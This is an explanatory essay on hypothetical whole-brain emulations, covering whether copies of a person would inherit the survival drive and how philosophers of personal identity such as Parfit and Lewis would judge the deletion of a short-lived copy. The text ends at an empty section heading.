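# Survival Drives in Emulated Humans

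## What is an emulated human, and what would deleting one mean?

An emulated human, or *emulation*, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The older term is "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson uses "em". Nobody has built one. The idea interests economists and philosophers largely because an emulation would have a human mind, but anyone running it could copy, stop or erase it. A faithful copy of a person should want to stay alive about as much as the person did. Yet much of the economic case for emulations assumes that employers will start a copy for one task and delete it afterwards.

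### Copying a brain without understanding it

To emulate a human, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to list its small parts and the connections between them, write a rule for how each kind of part responds to its inputs, and run all the rules together on a computer.

The fruit fly is the best worked example. Researchers preserve the fly's brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image every slice with an electron microscope and trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice. This gives them a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned such a map into a running model, published in *Nature* in 2024. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. It adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. The team took the strength of each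 connection from the map and multiplied it by a single constant found by trial and error, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, which a live fly extends when it tastes something sweet. This response came from the wiring, as nobody had programmed in a rule about sugar. The team also tested the model's predictions by activating the relevant cells in live flies with light, and some predictions held while others failed, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

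The case for inherited motives is the same argument on a much larger scale. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that scientists learn to model small brain units, such as synapses or cells, while still knowing little about how the whole brain is organised. He argued that if the model of each unit is good enough, the assembled model should behave in the same general way as the original brain, even if it misses some details. He compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without knowing why it works, and the new version keeps everything in it, including parts nobody has identified. By this argument, an emulation would inherit the wish to go on living just as it would inherit the ability to do arithmetic, wherever in the brain that wish is located.

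The same ignorance makes it hard to leave anything out of an emulation. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brains stay so poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks. On that assumption, an employer can't simply order a lawyer's skill without the lawyer's attachment to life. If engineers could remove that attachment cleanly, most of the puzzle about deletion would go away.

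Much depends on whether the emulation is "good enough", though. Hanson expected that models which fell a little short, for instance on the hormonal regulation of emotions, would mostly go mad or attempt suicide. So a poor copy might have a weaker or more distorted survival drive than the person it came from, and evidence from healthy humans would then be a bad guide to it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between emulation and simulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a large language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something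 up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. Similarly, the diary model might plead to be kept running because the diarist wrote such things, whereas an emulation would do so for the reasons the person had. The report adds that a model with the right kind of mechanism can still be inaccurate, so it treats faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the living brain. The argument that a copy inherits its original's motives requires both the right kind of mechanism and faithfulness.

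### How far the work has got

No human emulation exists, and the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts one "likely a few decades away". The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. They estimate that a map of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch single spikes, and most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. Work on flies is much further along. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord together,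 as SciTechDaily reported in *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of the male fly's nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus, as the largest brain map to date. A wiring map is not an emulation, however. The startup Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have joined an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, but The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 *Nature* paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. After a wave of fly-brain demonstrations that autumn, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", noting that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. For humans, a Stanford group plans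 to train a "digital twin" of the brain on data that it will spend five years collecting, but The Transmitter, in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), noted open questions about its usefulness and feasibility.

### Copies and how they are related

Suppose the technology works anyway, and consider one of Hanson's examples, a contract lawyer we'll call Ruth. A *snapshot* is a stored state of her brain from which an operator can start an emulation any number of times. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a snapshot at least every five subjective minutes. Subjective minutes are minutes as the emulation experiences them, since emulations can run faster or slower than a biological brain.

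A *fork* is the moment when one emulation becomes two or more that then have separate experiences. The copies are identical at first, but differences in their memories, values and plans then build up, a process called *divergence*. Divergence requires a model that can learn. Many current brain models have fixed connections, and an emulation of this kind could not form memories, so by the end of a day it would have gained very little that it could lose.

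All the emulations that descend from one scanned person make up a *copy family* (a "clan", in Hanson's later vocabulary). A *copy-sibling* of Ruth's shares some earlier state with her but has since diverged. A *copy-descendant* continues from the state she is in now. For example, a copy-sibling who split off this morning remembers Ruth's childhood as well as she does but knows nothing about her afternoon, while a copy-descendant remembers both.

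A *short-lived copy* is an emulation that an operator starts for one task and intends to end when the task is done. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur", and in his 2016 scenario spurs do most of the work.

### Stopping a copy

An operator takes a snapshot of Ruth and starts a short-lived copy from it at 9:00. The copy drafts a contract, works out that the client's accountant is hiding something, comes to like a colleague and decides that she wants to leave the firm. At 17:00 the operator stops her. The effect on her depends on which of four things the operator has done.

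If the operator *pauses* her, her state stays frozen on the hardware. When the operator resumes her, her next thought follows directly on her last one, and only the clock shows that time has passed. The pause destroys nothing, although she may have missed a lot in the meantime.

*Archiving* means saving the 17:00 state to storage and giving the hardware to somebody else. This destroys no information either, but her prospects are worse, because someone now has to decide to run her again, find the hardware and pay for it. If nobody ever does, she has no more of a future than if she had been erased. Still, archiving leaves open the possibility of running her again, and that might well matter to her.

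A *return to an earlier snapshot* is the confusing case. The operator loads and runs the 9:00 state. The person who wakes up is Ruth as of this morning, who believes the day is just starting and has no suspicions about the accountant. If the operator saved the 17:00 state first, the copy who worked all day is in an archive and a copy-sibling has taken her place. If not, eight hours of her are gone. Computer users would call this restoring from a backup. That term suggests a rescue, which would be accurate if the copy's hardware had burned out at 16:59, but she was still working perfectly well at 17:00.

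*Deletion* is stopping an emulation and erasing the state it has reached, so that nothing can continue from that state. The 9:00 snapshot may survive, along with the original Ruth and any number of siblings. The contract survives as a file, and the colleague still remembers her. The operator has destroyed everything that existed only in her 17:00 state: the day's memories, the suspicion, the new friendship as she felt it, and the decision to leave. An unsaved return to the 9:00 snapshot loses exactly the same information, but it also starts an emulation running from that snapshot, which a plain deletion does not.

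How much a deletion destroys therefore depends on which other snapshots and copies remain. If the operator also erases the 9:00 snapshot, but Ruth has another from last month and no other copies exist, the loss grows to a month. If the operator erases every snapshot and every copy, the whole person is gone, as in an ordinary death. The loss also grows with the time a copy has been running. A copy who forked eight years ago may have since changed careers and married, and deleting her destroys all of that even if the original snapshot survives.

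Hanson's 1994 article contains an early version of this accounting. He imagined someone making a copy as a gamble, when the copy would probably fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. He thought many people would refuse because they so disliked the prospect of "death", while others might think it little worse than being too drunk at a party to remember it afterwards, since they would lose only their experiences since the last copy. This correctly describes the information lost, which for the 17:00 copy is eight hours of experience. But it doesn't establish whether the woman facing deletion at 17:00 loses only those eight hours or loses everything while somebody very like her carries on. Theories of personal identity disagree about that, and the party comparison doesn't settle it, because the person who wakes up with a hangover is the same person who was at the party.

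### Where the question comes from

Most of the later discussion starts from Hanson's 1994 article, which predicted that evolution among copies would favour those who see deletion as forgetting over those who see it as death. In 2010 Carl Shulman used the term *superorganism* for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. This made willingness to be deleted a question about the power of groups as well as the attitudes of individuals.

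According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary written for an online reading group, Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that cheap copying will often make it convenient to create a copy and later turn it off. The summary describes this as "in a sense killing a person". Hanson's 2016 book describes a society in which most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. They see such an ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and do not call it death. Hanson is predicting the attitudes of the people who would come to fill such an economy, and does not claim that a randomly chosen person scanned tomorrow would be as calm about it.

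### Behaviour, consciousness and wrongness

Discussions of deletion often conflate what a copy would want and do, whether it has conscious experience, and whether deleting it is wrong. These three questions are fairly easy to separate.

Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload feels the same on the inside, or feels at all, but he replied that it must still act as if it feels, because it acts like the original brain. So if the original would have begged, bargained or hidden a backup when somebody came to end her life, and the copy sees deletion as the same kind of threat, a faithful copy will do those things too. The operator will have to deal with this behaviour whether or not the copy is conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly define emulation and discuss how to test it while expressly setting aside consciousness, ethics and the preservation of personality.

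Consciousness bears on whether deletion is wrong. If Ruth's copy isn't conscious, it is hard to see how erasing the 17:00 state wrongs the copy, though it might still wrong the original Ruth, who may have agreed to the scan on certain terms. A copy's behaviour is a less direct guide than one might expect. A copy might accept deletion quietly because somebody had picked her for her docility, so her acceptance would be poor evidence that nothing bad had happened. Another might resist a deletion that she had freely agreed to that morning.

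If an emulation existed, researchers could at least observe it to find out what it wants and does. Until one exists, the evidence has to come from people who might one day be scanned.

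## What makes humans avoid death, and which parts would a copy keep?

The term "survival instinct" covers several ways of avoiding death, which depend on different parts of the brain and respond to different kinds of information. A swimmer who runs out of air fights her way to the surface. A pedestrian jumps back from a car before he has time to think. A man lies awake after a worrying blood test, and a widow with a bad heart takes her pills because she wants to see her grandson finish school. A copy of a person might keep some of these responses and lose others.

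So it helps to divide the *survival drive*, meaning the whole set of reflexes, emotions, beliefs and plans that lead a person to avoid death, into four parts:

- *bodily alarms*, such as suffocation, pain and hunger, which respond to the state of the body
- *defensive circuits*, which respond to threats in the surroundings
- *dread of death*, which responds to the thought that one is going to die
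- *reasons to go on*, meaning the plans and attachments that make a person want a future

The boundaries are rough, because one part can set off another. The man with the blood test may well have a pounding heart.

### Alarms inside the body

The feeling of suffocation is the bodily alarm researchers can most easily set off in a laboratory. When a person holds her breath, the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in her blood, and much less from the shortage of oxygen. Sensors in the brainstem and in large arteries near the heart and throat detect the change. Breathing air with a lot of carbon dioxide causes the same urge within seconds. *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* credits Klein with the hypothesis that this reaction evolved as a suffocation monitor.

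In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (2007), Griez, Colasanti and colleagues gave 64 healthy people double breaths of air containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. Their distress rose with the dose, and its symptoms matched the psychiatric definition of panic. Older participants felt less distress. A separate review, *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation*, reports that healthy volunteers reliably become anxious and hungry for air but rarely have a full panic attack, whereas most people with panic disorder do. A faithful copy would presumably inherit the sensitivity of the person it was copied from.

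The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to a breath or two of gas under supervision, so they probably didn't believe they were about to die. The alarm went off anyway, because it responds to carbon dioxide. It can also fail to go off when somebody is dying. A worker who walks into a room full of pure nitrogen goes on breathing out carbon dioxide as usual, so it doesn't build up in her blood, and she can pass out and die from lack of oxygen without ever feeling short of breath.

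Pain responds to injured tissue, and hunger responds to falling energy supplies. An animal that acts on both tends to stay alive, even if it has no idea of death.

### Reacting to a threat

The pedestrian's jump depends on what the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls a *survival circuit*, a brain circuit that detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and organises a response to it (*Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, 2012). He lists circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction, and argues that mammals share the core parts of these circuits. When a defensive circuit becomes active, responses such as freezing or fleeing take priority over whatever the animal was doing. Its body prepares for exertion, its attention turns to the danger, and it forms a memory of what happened.

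Evolution has fixed some of the triggers. Rats react to the smell of predators, and primates have an inborn tendency to react to the sight of snakes and spiders. Animals learn other triggers by association. If a tone comes just before an electric shock often enough, a rat will freeze at the tone alone. Psychologists have traditionally called this procedure "fear conditioning", but LeDoux prefers "threat conditioning" because he thinks the freezing and the feeling of fear have different causes.

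In LeDoux's account, information about a threat takes two routes. One leads to the *amygdala*, a region deep in the brain that controls the behavioural and bodily responses. The other leads to the cortex, where circuits for thought and memory assemble the conscious feeling of fear. As evidence, LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, cites experiments in which researchers flashed threatening images too briefly for participants to notice. The images activated the amygdala and produced bodily reactions, but participants reported no fear, even when the researchers pressed them.

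Other researchers define fear differently. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, would keep the word "fear" for the state that moves a person to act, whether or not she feels anything. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, found no scientific consensus on what fear is. The dispute hardly affects the prediction that an emulated pedestrian would jump back from an emulated car, but it matters much more to anyone who hopes to make a copy calm about deletion. If LeDoux is right, quieting the circuit that makes a person flee would not necessarily quiet the feeling of fear.

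### Patients without a working amygdala

The clearest evidence that the bodily alarms and the defensive circuits can work separately comes from a few patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, studied one of these patients, a 44-year-old woman known as SM. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and stroked its tongue. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite, and somebody had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a haunted house,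 she walked ahead of a group of strangers, poked one of the actors in the head out of curiosity, and rated her fear at 0 throughout. She also scored near the bottom on each of eight fear questionnaires, which covered subjects from phobias to dying and which the team gave her several times over three years.

SM has other emotions, and she understands what fear is. She laughed at funny films and said that most people would find the frightening ones scary. Her IQ, memory and language are normal. Attackers have held her at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she remembered being upset and angry but not afraid. She is bad at noticing danger and at learning to avoid it, and the researchers think this has probably contributed to how often her life has been at risk. She said she disliked snakes, but this did very little to keep her away from them.

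The researchers expected a different result for danger signals from inside the body, which they thought would reach the brainstem directly. A larger team tested this on SM and two other women with amygdala damage, as the University of Iowa reported in *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Each woman took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked on the same gas. But in the minutes before the breath, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their heart rates rose, while the three patients had no fear.

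In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later retested two of the three, who are identical twins, with a drug that acts on the body much as adrenaline does, making the heart pound and breathing feel laboured. Both twins became anxious and one had a panic attack, as did four of 15 healthy volunteers. The twin who didn't panic felt her heart pounding but reported no breathlessness, although every healthy volunteer reported some. The panic may depend on feeling short of air, but one pair of twins can't establish that.

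All these results come from three women with the same rare disease. SM had not felt terror since her adolescence, so her brain has had decades to adapt. A commentary in The Psychologist raised the question of whether the patients really felt fear the way other people do, while noting that SM uses the word appropriately. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala isn't necessary for fear, and that its cells more likely serve as a sentinel for learning about threat and reward. Still, it is hard to dispute that SM, who wanted to pet a tarantula, fought to get a mask off her face.

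### The thought of dying

A man who lies awake after a blood test is reacting to a belief about his future, not to an immediate threat such as a lack of air or a predator.

*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* uses the example of a snake to summarise LeDoux's proposal about what being afraid for oneself requires. Someone can recognise a snake and know that snakes are dangerous from general knowledge alone. She becomes afraid for herself only when she also draws on memories of her own life and thinks of the snake as something that could hurt *her*. By this account, a copy would have what it needs to dread its own end, since it would have the original's memories and sense of self.

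It is harder to say how much of the dread would remain if a copy had the thought without the usual bodily reaction. SM scored close to the minimum on fear of dying, although her memory and understanding were intact. That is some reason to think that knowing one will die isn't frightening by itself and that the amygdala supplies part of the fear. But the patients who panicked on carbon dioxide also reported a fear of dying, so the fear can evidently arise in another way. William James and Carl Lange argued in the 1880s that feeling an emotion depends on feeling the changes in one's body. If they were right, a copy with no racing heart would feel a rather weak dread. LeDoux attributes the feeling to the cortex, and on that view a copy would keep more of it. The people who build an emulation face this question in practice, because they decide how much of a body it gets.

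*Terror management theory*, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, holds that people control their terror of death by clinging to their culture's values and to their own standing within that culture. In the usual experiment, some volunteers write about their own death and others write about another topic, such as watching television. All of them then rate two essayists, one who praises the volunteers' country and one who criticises it. Greenberg and colleagues reported in 1994 that American students who had written about death favoured the patriotic essayist more strongly than the other students did.

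*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) tried to repeat that experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. The effect didn't appear in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers or in those that worked out the procedure themselves. Defenders of the theory objected to how the project chose which data to count, and one failed replication doesn't refute every experiment in a large literature. But this was the theory's best-known effect, and the replication's sample was much larger than the original.

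Many people are afraid of dying and say so, and the failed replication in *Many Labs 4* doesn't cast doubt on that. It does count against confident predictions about the side effects of that fear. For instance, it would be unwise to plan an economy on the assumption that a copy who has just thought about her deletion will cling more tightly to the values of her copy family, and so accept her end for the family's sake, even though the theory would suggest something like this.

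### Reasons to go on

The widow who takes her pills may not be frightened at all. She has something that she wants to be alive for.

Bernard Williams (1973), in *The Makropulos Case*, distinguished two kinds of desire. A *conditional* desire assumes that the person will be alive. If the widow is going to be alive tomorrow, she wants a comfortable bed and no toothache. Her death would make these wishes pointless, but it wouldn't frustrate them. A *categorical* desire doesn't depend on that assumption. Her wish to see her grandson finish school gives her a reason to be alive when he does. Williams imagined a person calmly considering whether to go on living, and argued that, of the two, only a categorical desire can settle the question for her.

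His argument was philosophical, but it fits questionnaire evidence. In 1983, Marsha Linehan and colleagues asked people what would keep them from killing themselves. Those who had never seriously considered suicide gave more weight to reasons such as responsibility to their families than those who had. This is a correlation, and depression may make such reasons feel weaker. Still, it suggests that having reasons to live itself helps keep people from suicide.

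Williams also thought that these desires could run out. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. Everything that could happen to a person like her has already happened, she has become cold and bored, and she refuses to take any more of the elixir. The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures, such as music and good meals, don't wear out if people space them sensibly. Hanson had a related worry that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn.

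A copy who works for one day has no time to get bored. The short-lived copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, starts at 9:00 with every categorical desire Ruth had when the operator took the snapshot. A copy-sibling could satisfy some of these just as well. If she wants the client to get a sound contract, it makes no difference which copy drafts it. Other desires involve her own participation, and by 17:00 she has a few that no sibling shares, such as the wish to see more of a colleague she has come to like. These desires give her a reason to continue, even if she feels no dread.

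### Does a longer future make the fear worse?

An emulation might run for a very long time, so it could lose far more by dying than a human does. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that having more to lose would make people miserable if they stopped ageing but could still die in accidents. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) set out his argument in detail in *Life in Over-abundance* and reject it.

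Agar gives the example of driving to the cinema. The trip is worth making if the value of seeing the film is greater than the chance of dying on the way multiplied by the value of the rest of one's life. For somebody who no longer ages, the rest of life may be worth a hundred times more, while the film's value stays the same. Agar concludes that the film would have to be over a hundred times better for the trip to be as uncontroversial as it is today. Because the same reasoning applies to swimming and skiing, he predicts that people will withdraw from the world and that fear of death may come to dominate their lives.

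Bhattacharya and Simpson reply that this follows only if the trip is barely worth making now, which it isn't. To take invented figures, suppose that the drive carries a one in ten million chance of death. A driver with 40 years left has an expected loss of about two minutes of life, which is little to give up for an evening out. If she has 4,000 years left, the expected loss is about three and a half hours. A person who valued every future hour equally might well stay at home, and to this extent the arithmetic supports Agar more than his critics allow. But driving has also become much safer, with American deaths per mile at about a fifth of the 1950 rate, and somebody who spends centuries indoors gives up a great deal too, both of which support his critics.

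Bhattacharya and Simpson's stronger objection is that people don't fear death more, or act more cautiously, when they have more years to lose. If they did, the young would be the most cautious drivers, but surveys find that people become less willing to take risks as they age. Most people also believe that accidents happen to others, most drivers think they are better than average, and people tend to ignore risks below some threshold. Agar could answer that people who seek life extension will be unusually preoccupied with death. Bhattacharya and Simpson respond that they already are, and that the very health-conscious don't seem any more neurotic about remote risks than everyone else.

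Emulations change the example in two ways. First, accidents matter much less to them. With frequent snapshots, Ruth would lose a few minutes at most if a server burned out, provided she regards the restored copy as herself. Second, a short-lived copy is certain to be deleted at a set time, so the human habit of ignoring small probabilities would not protect her.

The evidence about age does seem to carry over to copies. If people with sixty years to lose are no more careful than people with twenty, the amount of life at stake probably doesn't determine how afraid they are. A copy who might have run for a thousand years needn't dread deletion any more than an ordinary person dreads death. Willingness to take risks is an imperfect measure of dread, and the young may have other reasons for driving fast. But Agar's mechanism doesn't show up between young and old, the one comparison where we could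 already expect to see it.

### What reaches the copy

An emulation reproduces a brain, but much of what triggers the survival drive comes from outside the brain. The parts of the drive therefore differ in which outside inputs someone must supply for them to work.

| Part of the drive | What the emulated brain must receive or contain | What an unannounced deletion supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily alarms | Signals from a simulated body, including blood gases, nerves and hormones | Nothing |
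| Defensive circuits | Simulated senses, and a body that can react | Nothing |
| Dread of death | Memory, and the belief that death is coming | Nothing, unless the copy already expects it |
| Reasons to go on | Memories, plans and attachments | Nothing new, though the copy has them already |

Ruth's emulated brainstem has no blood to sample, so whoever builds the emulation has to choose a carbon dioxide level for it. If they hold it at the normal level, she'll never feel that she is suffocating. They could prevent hunger the same way. This gives them more control than any employer has over a human body.

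Builders can't leave the inputs blank. Hanson expected both poor copies and any upload with no connection to the world to go mad or kill themselves. He guessed that crude fingers and crude eyes or ears might be enough for an upload to find life worth living and to do useful work, such as writing novels or mathematics, but nobody has been able to test this. If he was right, a copy could inherit every part of the human survival drive and still seek its own death because its circumstances were unbearable, as some people do. Hormones are a particular difficulty because they and the immune system affect how easily a defensive response starts and how strong it is. A builder who got the hormones slightly wrong might produce a copy that is unusually placid, or one that flinches whenever a telephone rings.

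Suppose the builders have done everything well, and the operator deletes Ruth at 17:00 without warning. The computer completes one step of the simulation and doesn't begin the next. Her carbon dioxide hasn't risen and nothing in her virtual office looks threatening. Like the worker in the nitrogen-filled room, she gets no signal that anything is wrong, and unlike that worker she doesn't even become drowsy.

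Her defensive circuits couldn't learn to expect it either. A rat learns to freeze at the tone because it survives the shock that follows. The copy who reaches 17:00 doesn't survive, and the 9:00 snapshot contains no trace of what happened to her, so after a thousand such days the Ruth who wakes at 9:00 would have the same reflexes as on the first morning.

If she finds out at 16:50, however, the news comes as words, which are enough for the parts of the drive that depend on memory and belief. She can think about her own end, the colleague, and the plan to leave the firm. These thoughts may then set off the rest of the drive. The healthy volunteers sweated before breathing the gas because they knew it was coming, while the patients without an amygdala didn't react this way. Waiting for an unpleasant minute is not the same as waiting for death, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that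 a copy with an intact amygdala and a simulated heart would feel that heart begin to pound.

An operator might therefore prefer that short-lived copies not know the terms of their employment. This would be difficult to arrange for Ruth, who is a contract lawyer. She wakes up with everything she knew at the time of the snapshot, including how firms use copies, and she can work out the rest from the current date.

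### Removing the drive by editing

If signals and secrecy aren't enough, the operator might try to edit the brain model. The obvious first attempt is to copy SM's brain damage in software by no longer simulating the cells of the amygdala. In some ways this would be much easier than brain surgery. Unlike a neurologist with a patient, the operator could edit one copy, compare her with an unedited copy from the same snapshot, and start again from that snapshot if the result was bad.

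The experiments on amygdala damage suggest what this edit might achieve. The edited Ruth would probably be less afraid of threats around her, and she might not sweat at 16:50. But she would still panic if something went wrong with her simulated breathing. She might even panic more easily, since all three patients panicked and only a quarter of the healthy volunteers did. The University of Iowa researchers suggested from this difference that a working amygdala normally restrains panic. The operator would have to deal with suffocation separately, either by another edit or by keeping her carbon dioxide constant. Even reducing her defensive responses to outside threats may take more than one edit, as LeDoux thinks a single circuit is unlikely to handle them all.

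Even without fear, she could object out of anger. SM was angry about the people who had attacked her, and a fearless lawyer who has just learned that her employer intends to erase her might be angry too. She would also have the skills to draft a legal complaint.

The edit could also damage the abilities the employer is paying for. *The risks of unconcern* says the circuitry that detects threats supports both survival and wellbeing, and argues that low sensitivity to threat can have unfortunate consequences. SM does well on intelligence tests, but she has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and learning from danger. Much of a contract lawyer's job is imagining what could go wrong and noticing when the other side is nervous. Nobody knows whether a fearless person would be worse at this, but the edit seems an odd risk to take.

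That leaves Ruth's reasons to go on, which no known lesion removes without other damage. They are spread through her memories, her affection for particular people, her curiosity about how the accountant's story will end and her pride in doing careful work. An editor could perhaps weaken all of these together, as severe depression does, but a lawyer edited this way to not mind being deleted at 17:00 wouldn't care much about the quality of the contract either. If engineers came to understand brains far better than Hanson assumed, they might learn to make someone care about the contract but not about her own future. Until then, a firm might find it easier to look for people who already feel that way.

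## Would a copy see its own deletion as death if others like it went on?

A person might want very much to go on living and still accept deletion, because she believes that she will be alive afterwards if one of her copy-siblings is. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on what makes somebody today the same person as somebody tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about this, and have argued about it largely through imaginary cases that resemble emulation.

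Suppose that Ruth, the contract lawyer, is already an emulation and forks at 9:00. The *continuing Ruth* goes on with her ordinary life. The short-lived copy drafts the contract until 17:00, when the operator deletes her without saving her state. Both start from the same state and are software, so neither has a body that would make her the original.

### Psychological continuity

On a *psychological* theory of identity, a person continues to exist as long as her memories, beliefs, intentions and the rest of her mental life carry on from day to day in the right way. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this idea in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* by imagining a teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying his brain and body. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where a second machine builds a replica out of new matter.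 The replica remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies on Earth and somebody exactly like him walks out on Mars.

Parfit thought that both sides were giving identity too much weight. He argued that what matters in survival is *Relation R*, which he defined as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause" (quoted in Shulman 2010, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*). *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, as she was then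 to herself the day before, and so on back to the child. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit counted connectedness as strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. He also thought that the right cause could be any cause, so a scanner and a radio could preserve Relation R as well as a brain does.

Relation R can hold between one person and two later people, but identity can't. By lunchtime the continuing Ruth is eating soup with her sister, while the short-lived copy is reading a clause about indemnities. They are two different people, so Ruth before the fork can't be the same person as both, and nothing about the fork gives either a better claim to be her. Yet each has everything Ruth would ordinarily have had by surviving until lunchtime. Parfit concluded that dividing is about as good as surviving,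 even if the person who divides is neither of the people who result.

### The branch line

In Parfit's *Branch-Line Case*, the traveller later uses a new scanner that leaves his body in place but damages his heart. He will die within days, while the replica on Mars can expect another forty years. Over an intercom, the replica promises to care for the traveller's children and finish his book, which the traveller finds only slightly consoling. Parfit nevertheless argued that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He reached the same verdict again in Parfit (1987), where he noted that his view of the self is close to a Buddhist one.

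The short-lived copy is on a branch line that ends at 17:00. According to Parfit, she should expect something about as good as going on living, but that verdict is hard to derive from Relation R alone. Parfit (1993) himself pointed out that if A divides into B and C, A is psychologically continuous with both, but B and C are not psychologically continuous with each other. The continuing Ruth remembers nothing the copy did after 9:00 and has none of the intentions the copy has formed since. Once the operator deletes the copy, nobody's later mental states continue from hers.

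*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues instead that Parfit's own definitions make Relation R hold across the branches, in which case the copy would survive in her sibling. We can approach the disagreement by asking which chains of links should count. From the copy at 16:59, a chain of strong links leads back through her day to 9:00, and another leads forward from there to the continuing Ruth. If a chain may run back in time and then forward again, the two women are continuous. But such a chain holds however much the branches have diverged, so it would connect the copy just as well to a sibling who forked off thirty years ago, joined a convent and has forgotten all her law. A copy who wants comfort from her sibling would do better to think about how much the two still share, which shrinks over time.

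### Two people from the start

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that Relation R matters, but wanted to keep the common-sense idea that people want their own continued existence. He treated a person as extended in time and made up of *stages*, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they part. On this account, there were two women all along, and they shared every stage until 9:00. *Survival and Identity*, a course text named after Lewis's article, explains that Relation R links stages, whereas identity concerns whole people.

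Parfit objected to this account with a case very like that of a short-lived copy. One of two people dies soon after they divide, and the other lives for many years. Before the division they share a stage, which includes an ordinary wish to survive. The one who dies early doesn't get what she wished for, even though Relation R links the shared stage to somebody who lives on. Lewis replied in his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that a shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't include a wish on behalf of only one of them. The nearest thing is a plural wish, "let us survive". In the strong sense this is a wish that both survive, and in the weak sense it is a wish that at least one does, which comes true.

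At 8:59, then, two women share one brain and one wish, and the weak version of that wish will come true if either of them lives on. After the fork, the short-lived copy has her own thoughts again and can wish that *she* in particular survives. That wish fails at 17:00. So on Lewis's account she dies, at Ruth's full age, although the weak wish she shared that morning came true.

On Lewis's account, if Ruth wonders whether she will ever see Paris, she is wondering whether some person who includes her present stage sees Paris at a later one. By the same reasoning, Ruth at 8:59 can truly say both that she will be at home this evening and that an operator will delete her at 17:00, so she has nothing to be unsure about. *Fissioning in prospect and retrospect* (2010), a blog post on cases like this, at first described Lewis's view as giving her an even chance of ending up as either woman, until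 a commenter corrected it. The commenter added that Dilip Ninan had developed a variant of Lewis's view that does allow her to worry about which one she will turn out to be.

### Brains, bodies and further facts

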